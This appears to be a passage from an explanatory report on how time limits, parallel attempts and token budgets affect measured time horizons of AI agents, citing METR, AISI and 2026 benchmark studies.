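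An agent can avoid some waiting, though, by running several experiments at once, choosing smaller ones, or doing other work until the results come in, and a company can buy faster machines. People can do these things too, so the comparison should be between the waiting that people and AI systems each need. Still, AI can speed up some tasks much more than others that take people the same time. An AI might finish a ten-hour writing task in minutes, but if a ten-hour task consists mostly of one training run, the AI will need most of the ten hours.

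### Giving both sides the same clock

Ngo's definition limits only the human's time. Under an alternative rule, the person and the AI get the same number of hours, and the better result wins. Speed then counts directly, because a faster system can make more attempts and correct more mistakes before time runs out.

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024. METR also uses the problems in its time-horizon suite. In one, the task is to repair a model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) have been scrambled. Scoring is graded, so an attempt that stops at any point still gets a score. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave AI agents the same problems.

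| Time for each side | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, which helped most when time was short. The experts gained more from additional hours. But the 32 hours combined separate attempts, so that row does not show anyone working on a problem for 32 hours without a break.

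The eight-hour result has probably reversed since then. In the time-horizon suite, an agent passes a RE-Bench problem by matching the average score that people reach in about eight hours. The best recent models have horizons of around a working week. With the curve from the earlier worked example (β = 1), an agent with a 40-hour horizon would pass 40/48, or 83%, of its runs on eight-hour tasks. The success rate on open-ended research problems may be lower than on typical tasks of that length, but it would have to be more than 33 percentage points lower to fall below half.

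It is harder to judge whether people would still win with 32 hours, because that depends on how well agents use extra time. In late 2025 they often used it badly. *ReX-MLE* (2025) gave agents three days instead of one on four medical imaging challenges, and most hardly improved.

Results from 2026 are more varied. Agents in *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) had eight hours to speed up software for training and running AI models. GPT-6 Astra sped it up by more than 10% on 16 of 20 tasks and took 3 hours 36 minutes on average, less than half the time allowed. Li and colleagues scored their agents' work every half hour, and the average rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the three hours. On the 47 tasks outside the benchmark's new reconstruction category, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.53 after an hour. By the end, Sol had reached 0.58 and Astra 0.56, so the older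 model gained slightly more from the extra time, as the experts had in RE-Bench.

A time limit can also affect an agent that never reaches it. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, Anthropic's Opus scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when it was told it had eight hours instead of four. Yet 38 of its 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. When the limit was four hours, it often stopped after about one. GLM-5.3 worked for the same amount of time and scored the same on that task whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

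In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on a task for a stated length of time. When they asked for 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times longer and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times longer. Fable adjusted much more on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. Running time can also include idle time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up.

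Evaluators who give AI agents and people equal time therefore have to decide what to do when an agent stops early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, when a human researcher might have kept improving the paper. It also notes that the organisers of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Telling a model to continue makes the result a better measure of what it can do in the time allowed, but a worse measure of what it does without prompting.

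### Which systems an equal clock favours

Giving AI systems the same time limit as people favours fast systems, especially on short tasks. A model that writes 80 tokens per second can write 4,800 in a minute and about 2.3 million in eight hours. If it needed 1,000 tokens of reasoning to judge a sentence's grammar, it would take about 12 seconds. It would therefore fail as a 1-second AGI under this limit even if its answers were always right, although it would pass under Ngo's own rule. On a month-long task, the same model could write more than 200 million tokens, so the time limit would rarely be the reason it failed.

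Slow systems do badly under a short time limit, even if they would eventually solve the task. If Li and colleagues had stopped their runs after one hour instead of three, hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro thirteenth instead of eighth. Hy4 needs fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would drop because its steps are slow. Some of that slowness may come from the servers, in which case running the same model on better hardware would change the ranking.

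Many benchmarks give AI systems much less time than people would need for the same work. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2 to 10 hours for software projects that, by the researchers' estimate, would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Even a 40-hour project with a 10-hour limit would require an agent to work four times faster than an expert. No agent completed more than 30% of its runs, and 31% of the failures that the researchers classified were timeouts. The 14-hour MirrorCode run would also have timed out under these limits, although the engineer it was compared with would have needed weeks.

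Only some of those runs would have succeeded with more time, because many of the agents that ran out of time were repeating themselves. One scaffold accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues examined, and 32% of the agents' actions with that scaffold exactly repeated an earlier action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run is often a sign of mistakes. A time limit stops both stuck agents and slow ones that are still making progress, and the final score does not distinguish them.

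Human time is useful because it is stable, and an equal clock also loses some of that stability. Suppose an agent reliably completes tasks that take a person ten hours, but spends 12 hours on each, 60% of it waiting for the model. Under an equal clock, it fails every task. If its owner pays for a fast mode that makes the model 2.5 times faster, each run takes 4.8 + 7.2/2.5 = 7.7 hours and the agent passes, although the model's abilities haven't changed. A new data centre could produce the same improvement. Equal budgets in money would account for the price of the extra speed, but the result would then depend on prices.

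Giving people and AI systems the same amount of time makes most sense when the outside world sets the deadline. A company repairing a security flaw before attackers find it has the same number of hours whether it assigns the work to an engineer or an AI agent, and a correct repair that arrives too late is worth little. For a question such as whether AI could ever write an operating system, it matters much less whether the AI takes a week or a year.

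## Do many attempts in parallel amount to a longer task?

A limit on running time does not stop an evaluator from giving a system ten attempts at a task, because ten copies of an agent can work at the same time. The copies can each try the whole task, in the hope that one gets it right, or divide the work between them. Either way, they can do many hours of AI work in one hour, but that doesn't necessarily mean the AI can do longer tasks.

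### Scoring the best of several attempts

Under a best-of-*k* rule, a system makes *k* attempts at a task and passes if any of them succeeds. Researchers call the resulting success rate pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that passes a task half the time would pass at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt would reach 65% with ten attempts.

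Extra attempts would also greatly lengthen the time horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example has a four-hour horizon and passes a task of *t* hours with probability 4/(4 + *t*). With five independent attempts, it needs only a 13% chance on each to have a 50% chance of passing at least once. It has that 13% chance on tasks of about 27 hours, so its horizon would rise to about 27 hours. With ten attempts, its horizon would be about 56 hours.

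These figures assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can often run tests, and a mathematician can check a formal proof by computer. A doctor with ten AI-written answers to a medical question has no such test.

One substitute is to take the most common answer, but this works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two working programs may share almost no lines of code.

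Another substitute is to let the model choose. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, let agents submit many answers in one run and normally counted the best. When it counted only the first or last answer from runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on a set of medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

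More attempts raise the chance that an imperfect checker will accept a wrong answer, just as they raise the chance of a correct one. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, an agent making ten independent attempts at a task it cannot do has a 40% chance of "passing". McFadyen and colleagues found that the AI judge for one of their question sets accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. Even that rate could add half a percentage point to the score with ten attempts, and almost five points with a hundred.

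### Why five attempts don't give 97%

Attempts by the same agent are far from independent. GPT-5 shows how much this matters, since its results on METR's tasks close to its horizon split roughly into thirds: always passed, always failed and mixed. Suppose that its chance on each mixed task is 50%. Its overall success rate with one attempt is then

$$\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(0.5)=50\%.$$

With five attempts, the mixed third rises to 97% and nothing else changes, so the overall rate is

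$$\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(0.97)\approx 66\%.$$

| Attempts | Success rate if all attempts were independent | Success rate with one third always, one third never, one third mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

The independence formula is wrong here because it treats an average over many tasks as the chance of success on each one. Copies of a model also share the same training and gaps in knowledge. If breaking a cipher requires an attack that the model doesn't know, a tenth copy is unlikely to know it either.

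The effect on the horizon is correspondingly smaller. If a third of the tasks are still mixed at somewhat greater lengths, five attempts would extend the four-hour horizon to about 7.6 hours, compared with 27 hours if the attempts were independent. Unlimited attempts would double it to eight hours.

That ceiling may be too low for a very large number of attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail all six of METR's runs about 74% of the time, making the task look impossible. But a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed may be like this. A few more attempts would hardly help, but hundreds might, if someone could pay for them and had a checker good enough to find a correct result.

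### One long attempt or ten short ones

Ten attempts use up to ten times as many tokens as one. If the total is fixed, each of the ten gets a tenth of the tokens, and the evaluator has to choose between one long attempt (serial compute) and several shorter ones (parallel compute).

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. For each total budget, they calculated how often a single run would succeed with all the tokens and how often at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth each. This is how the models did on average at the largest budgets:

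| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
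| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Parallel attempts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks. In the other three, the agent writes files, runs programs and builds on the results in a persistent environment, and each new attempt has to start that work from the beginning. If it takes two million tokens to understand a program and repair it, ten attempts with one million each will all fail, while one attempt with ten million has a good chance. Below the budgets in the last column, splitting the tokens did not help.

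Many runs in this comparison stopped well short of their token limits. On the two question sets, at least 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A single run could therefore leave most of its tokens unused, while ten fresh starts gave the model more chances to produce a different answer. The advantage of parallel attempts on these benchmarks may come more from using extra tokens than from using the same number better.

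Some of the gain on HealthBench may also be noise. McFadyen and colleagues compared its AI judge with two stronger ones. Where the stronger judges agreed, the original judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. They concluded that these errors cancel out on average and do not explain the gain. But taking the best of ten results favours errors that raise scores, so the errors probably don't cancel out completely.

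The gains on the other three benchmarks are small, and FrontierMath's is especially uncertain. The study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is about a third of a problem.

Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, and Opus 4.6 did so on TerminalBench too. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but newer models may be better at noticing their own mistakes and changing their approach within a run, which would explain the pattern.

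All these figures assume that the best of the ten attempts is always chosen, which is hardest to do where parallel attempts help most. Software usually comes with tests that can help identify the best attempt, but parallel attempts raised the agents' scores on SWE-Bench Pro by only about three points. The gain on medical questions was 28 points, but the person asking would usually have no way to tell which answer was best.

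### A thousand one-hour problems

Copies of an agent can also work on different parts of a job. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats a search for particular passages in ten million words of text the same way, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could easily share the reading.

The rule separates the total amount of labour from the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. The thousand problems take a thousand hours of labour, but a thousand people could finish them in an hour. A thousand programmers could not finish a thousand-hour debugging job in an hour, because its steps have to happen in order.

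Errors can also do more damage in a chain of dependent steps than in separate problems, because one uncorrected error can spoil everything after it. An agent that solves each of a thousand separate maths problems half the time will solve about 500, and those answers are useful even if the rest are wrong. But an agent that gets each stage of a 100-stage job right 99% of the time, without correcting any errors, will complete the whole job only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37).

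Extra attempts help such a job much more if someone can check each stage. Two independent attempts at the whole job raise the chance of success from 37% to 60%. Two attempts at every stage, with a reliable check before the next one begins, raise it to 99%, because both attempts at a stage would fail only once in 10,000 times. Either approach at most doubles the amount of work. Parallel attempts can therefore provide the reliability that a long task requires, as long as the task can be split into stages with a test at the end of each.

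METR's rule applies to work that people can split "trivially", and many large projects are harder to classify. Hundreds of programmers can split the writing of an operating system, but only after someone has decided what the parts are and how they fit together. That planning is a long task, and hiring more programmers does not shorten it. The length of the project under METR's rule therefore depends on how well the planners divide it.

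### Comparing an AI with a team

Ngo accounts for parallel work by comparing the AI with more people. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI has to beat any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. By superintelligence, Ngo usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo everyone on Earth working together for a year.

Stating the time each person has (*t*) and the number of people (*n*) separately distinguishes cases that a total in person-hours would treat as the same. A thousand people working for an hour and one person working for a thousand hours both put in a thousand person-hours. They might do equally well on a thousand maths problems, but on a long debugging job the group would barely have started when its hour ran out. A system could therefore beat the group easily on that job and still be far worse than the person with a thousand hours.

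Ngo expects the first 100-hour AGIs to be far better than any person at one-hour tasks. But being that good at one-hour tasks does not imply being able to do 100-hour tasks, and a hundred copies of a 1-hour AGI may be no use on a task that takes one person a hundred hours.

The (*t*,*n*) comparison also suggests that a system that gets many attempts can fairly be compared with a group of experts. Ten experts can always work separately and hand in the best result, just as ten copies of an agent can. People with different training probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, so the group may gain more from its ten attempts. The experts still have to agree on which result is best, and on an open-ended task they may choose badly.

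Ngo's original *t*-AGI definition doesn't specify how many copies of the AI may run. But the natural reading is that the AI must produce one piece of work to compare with each expert's. On that reading, a system that writes ten articles has to choose one, and is judged on that one even if another was better.

### A search by 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes a project that mixes all these kinds of parallel work. Anthropic reported that its AI had found an unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

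*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Anthropic's team asked agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review. The discovery of the CRISPR-like system began when one agent read the DNA next to an unusual enzyme and noticed repeats "by eye".

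Multiplying 950 agents by 21 hours gives about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. That figure is an upper limit on how long the agents ran, because many sessions began partway through that period. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, an average of about 227,000 each. A model that writes 80 tokens per second could produce that many in about 750 hours. Agent-hours measure AI running time, not how long people would have needed.

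Nobody has timed people on the same search, and the available clues point to very different lengths:

- **A few hours.** By METR's rule, sifting through the database is a short task done many times. The longest indivisible piece might be what the successful agent did: spot the repeats, count them, compare them with known systems and search the literature. An expert might need a few hours for that, though this is a guess.
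- **Weeks or months.** Anthropic hopes that searches of this kind can reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours, according to 张 (2026), in *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 3,564 candidate families, they would take 594 hours, or about 15 working weeks. A hundred experts could do it in a day.
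- **Four years.** A biologist in Copenhagen says that his team had been studying the same enzymes for that long, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports. But a team that studies enzymes for four years does much more than find them.

In Ngo's terms, the sifting looks like a task with a large *n* and a small *t*, perhaps a hundred people working for a day. The project probably also had a longer serial part, since the agents had to decide which leads to follow and use earlier results to set later tasks. It is unclear how much of the 21.5 hours went into such decisions, so the search is weak evidence that these agents could do a months-long task whose steps all depend on one another.

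The search also needed someone to recognise a good result. The agents did the first selection, but Anthropic's scientists reviewed the 19 reports and carried out the laboratory tests. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, found that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA. By late September the team had not yet shown that the enzyme works, and nobody knew what the system does, questions that more agents searching the database could not settle.

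There is also a dispute about how much the agents did on their own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen doubted that Claude had made the discovery independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. In October, Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported controversy over the discovery.

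Yoon and colleagues point to transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats directly from the DNA. These support the claim that an agent noticed the pattern, but Anthropic's scientists had already chosen at least the family of enzymes to search. If they also steered the agents towards a promising part of that family, the human time that the agents replaced would be shorter by however long a biologist needs to find that part.

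## How does the token budget change the measured time horizon?

An evaluator who allows an agent only one attempt still has to decide how many tokens the agent may use. If the agent reaches the limit, the run ends and counts as a failure, even if the agent was a few steps from finishing. Long tasks usually need more tokens than short ones, so a fixed budget tends to cut off runs on the longest tasks first.

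Suppose an agent could do any task but always needed a million tokens for each hour a person would take. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it would pass every task of up to 2.5 hours and fail every longer one, so its measured horizon would be 2.5 hours. With 50 million tokens, its horizon would be 50 hours. In this extreme case, the horizon measures only the budget. Real agents also fail because they lack some ability, and a list of only passes and fails does not show which failures came from running out of tokens.

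### Twenty times the tokens on security tasks

*More compute, more capability*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, shows how much the token budget can change the measured time horizon. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter than the 50% horizons in METR's headline figures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

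| 80% horizon on AISI's security tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. If horizons double every 80 days, they grow nearly fivefold in six months. If the trend is 60% steeper, they double every 50 days and grow twelvefold in the same period.

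The trend line became steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. If twenty times the tokens had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the line would have moved up without changing slope. AISI had seen signs of this difference between newer and older models in March, when it tested larger budgets with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while many earlier models had levelled off quickly. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

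The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and most of the suite's human times are experts' estimates. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, the best models passed nearly every task, so in May AISI considered uncapped horizons impossible to calculate. It kept the cap partly for that reason and partly to make results comparable over time.

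The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty, as it does for METR's own 80% horizons. In January, METR (2026) called those horizons something of an afterthought.

The May results also show that agents can complete some long tasks under the cap. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks on every run within 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview passed all six. This is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only two hours at the same budget, unless the best models failed many shorter tasks or the fitted trend is below their individual results.

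### How many tokens a longer task needs

To find out how token use grows with task length, AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each task. It found one for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, using results from 20 models on the first set and 11 on the second. The fewest tokens that any agent needed rose with human time *t* roughly as a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto t^{\,a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

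A task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The pattern holds for the runs that used the fewest tokens, so part of the increase comes from the work itself rather than from wasteful agents. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, though, and AISI has tested it only in software and security.

Token totals are much larger than the text an agent writes, because they usually include everything the model reads. An agent typically rereads the record of its work at every step, so 100 steps with an average record of 50,000 tokens use five million tokens for reading alone.

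As a rough illustration, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise much faster than the exponent allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would raise token use from thousands to tens of millions at most. The illustration would fit only if the gap in token use between typical runs and the most efficient ones grew much wider as tasks got longer, and AISI had not published the full analysis when it gave these figures. Results from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, fit the power law better. An expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

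The results for the frontier give a second exponent. Twenty times the tokens bought seven times the horizon, so if the horizon *h* grows as a power of the budget *B*,

$$h \propto B^{\,b}, \qquad b = \frac{\log 7}{\log 20} \approx 0.65.$$

The two exponents can't be compared directly, although this one looks close to the lower end of the first range, because the first gives the tokens needed for a task of a given length and the second gives the task length that a given number of tokens allows. Inverting the first makes task length grow as tokens to the power 1/*a*, which is between 1 and 1.4. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times as large would let them do tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The frontier would then have risen from two hours to between 40 and 144 hours, but AISI measured 14 hours.

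The gap exists because the two exponents measure different things. The power law compares different tasks, using the cheapest success by any agent on each, and leaves out tasks that no agent solved. The second exponent tracks models as their token budgets grow, and requires them to succeed 80% of the time. An agent with enough tokens to finish a task can still fail because it doesn't know the right attack or never noticed an early mistake, and more tokens help less with those problems. Some of the gap may also come from the suite, which has no tasks long enough to measure a 40-hour horizon.

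Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had drawn this distinction in February in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026). He separates using more tokens because the task is bigger from using more tokens on a task of the same size. He expects an agent's horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, as a person's does, and then to level off. Where results are easy to check, he thinks there may be a long stretch in between in which, for example, eight times the compute doubles the horizon, an exponent of one third. AISI's exponent of 0.65 lies between this and full proportionality, though Greenblatt's curves were illustrations, not measurements.

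The philosopher Toby Ord replied that METR's data showed an even steeper start, with some horizons growing as roughly the fifth power of compute. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves came from scoring long runs as if they had been stopped earlier. Suppose an agent with a budget of ten million tokens leaves a necessary step until it has used nine million. The run then counts as a failure at every budget below nine million, although the agent might have done the step sooner if it had known its budget was smaller. This makes the curve too low at small budgets and too steep afterwards. Ord accepted the point.

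AISI's July horizons have the same weakness, because AISI counted a run as a failure at any budget it had exceeded before succeeding. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently. If so, the true horizon at the small budget would be longer than AISI's figure, and the larger budget would lengthen the horizon less than sevenfold.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

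Security tasks suit long runs because an agent can try an attack and see whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested large token budgets on other kinds of work: software, mathematics, medical questions and expert questions. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older parts so it could keep working for millions of tokens. The researchers added existing results from two security benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

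The agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, under two feedback conditions. In one, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was correct, or gave a partial score on the medical questions, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. The security runs all used feedback on correctness.

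A run's score counts as zero until the run reaches its best score, and as that best score from then on. Averaging the runs gives a curve of performance against tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as levelling off if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain beyond the usual budget (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
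|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 3 of 6 in each condition |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
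| Security challenges | – | 50 million | – | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | 3 of 5 |

The fifth column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, in powers of ten. By this measure, TerminalBench improves almost as fast as FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues found little to gain beyond TerminalBench's usual budget, but they counted from the top of the usual range, and going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is an increase of only 37%. The top of the range also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while half its tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so the usual budget for a typical task is much smaller. AISI's July report starts from one million tokens instead and finds a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by ten million.

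Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with standard deviations almost as large as the average gains. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones generally kept improving, though the study used only 12 problems.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens in a single run, but they had not reached the limit of what they could do. Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain came within three answers. Separate attempts in parallel raised it further. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have levelled off because the questions depend mostly on knowledge, because the AI judge could not recognise better answers, or because the scaffold did not suit the task.

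Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 percentage points to the success rate with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Someone asking an expert question usually can't provide such feedback, so the curve without it is more realistic for Humanity's Last Exam, although that curve still counts the best answer in each run.

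Repeated answers ended most runs on the other benchmarks too. Without feedback, 34% of runs on TerminalBench used up their tokens, compared with 8% on SWE-Bench Pro and 6% on FrontierMath. The rest stopped when another model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger budget cannot help these runs, so some of the levelling off may come from the stopping rule, since an agent that had repeated itself three times might still have found something new later.

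McFadyen and colleagues also looked at why newer models do better with large budgets. Newer models solved more tasks at least twice in five runs on all six benchmarks they could analyse, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Newer models' longer horizons in AISI's security tests therefore probably come more from solving harder tasks than from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

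### Do agents level off?

METR tries to keep the token budget from limiting the measured horizon by giving agents so many tokens that more would not help. Kwa and colleagues set their limits high enough for success rates to level off. METR then calculates what the horizon would be at each smaller budget, counting runs unfinished by that point as failures. If the horizon stops rising well before the limit, the budget was probably large enough.

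The results for 2025 models support this practice. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, partly because technical differences made each action consume more tokens. The model used the tokens well, but gained little from those beyond the first five million. Some models' curves jump just before the limit because the scaffold reminds agents to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens.

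In February, METR (2026) also measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, with a budget of eight million tokens. The curve did not clearly flatten, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. In the preliminary result, the horizon barely changed. This shows that a rising curve does not always mean that a larger budget would help. An agent that knows its budget may spread its work over the tokens it has.

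These checks involved models with horizons of a few hours, but the best recent models have horizons of about a working week, roughly 15 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. AISI's power law implies that tasks 15 times as long need 7 to 15 times as many tokens. If five million tokens were enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and newer models don't use tokens more efficiently, measuring a week-long horizon would take roughly 33 to 74 million, which is more than METR's highest limit in 2025.

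An average over a whole suite can also hide gains on the longest tasks. Tasks of eight hours or more made up about one in seven of METR's January 2026 suite. If extra tokens raised success on those tasks by ten percentage points and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 1.4 points. The curve would look almost flat, even though the agents had improved at the tasks that determine whether they have a long horizon.

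In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, the blogger joelbkr also expects models from April 2026 to make better use of much larger budgets than earlier models did. When OpenAI released PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, in April 2025, the best models levelled off after a few hours of work.

MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs, tests longer work directly. Epoch AI allowed up to a billion tokens per attempt in the original study, with different budgets for the largest programs, and allows ten billion on the leaderboard. AISI cites one model that used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. Useful work can therefore continue far beyond 32 million tokens, at least when a task is this long. MirrorCode is a favourable case,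 though, because the agent knows exactly what the finished program should do and can test its work against that, whereas a researcher with a vague question has much less guidance. Epoch AI also limits leaderboard attempts to seven days, which would rule out a run like the 19-day one in the original study even if it had tokens left.

Other studies find that performance improves at a decreasing rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all four kept improving. It measured improvement in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because if eleven attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best one is among any ten of them ten times as often as it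 is the one left over.

Several systems improved faster than that at small budgets, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. At larger budgets, their gains shrank until continuing a run improved results no faster than starting again. So even if an agent's curve never flattens, continuing a run may stop being better than starting again.

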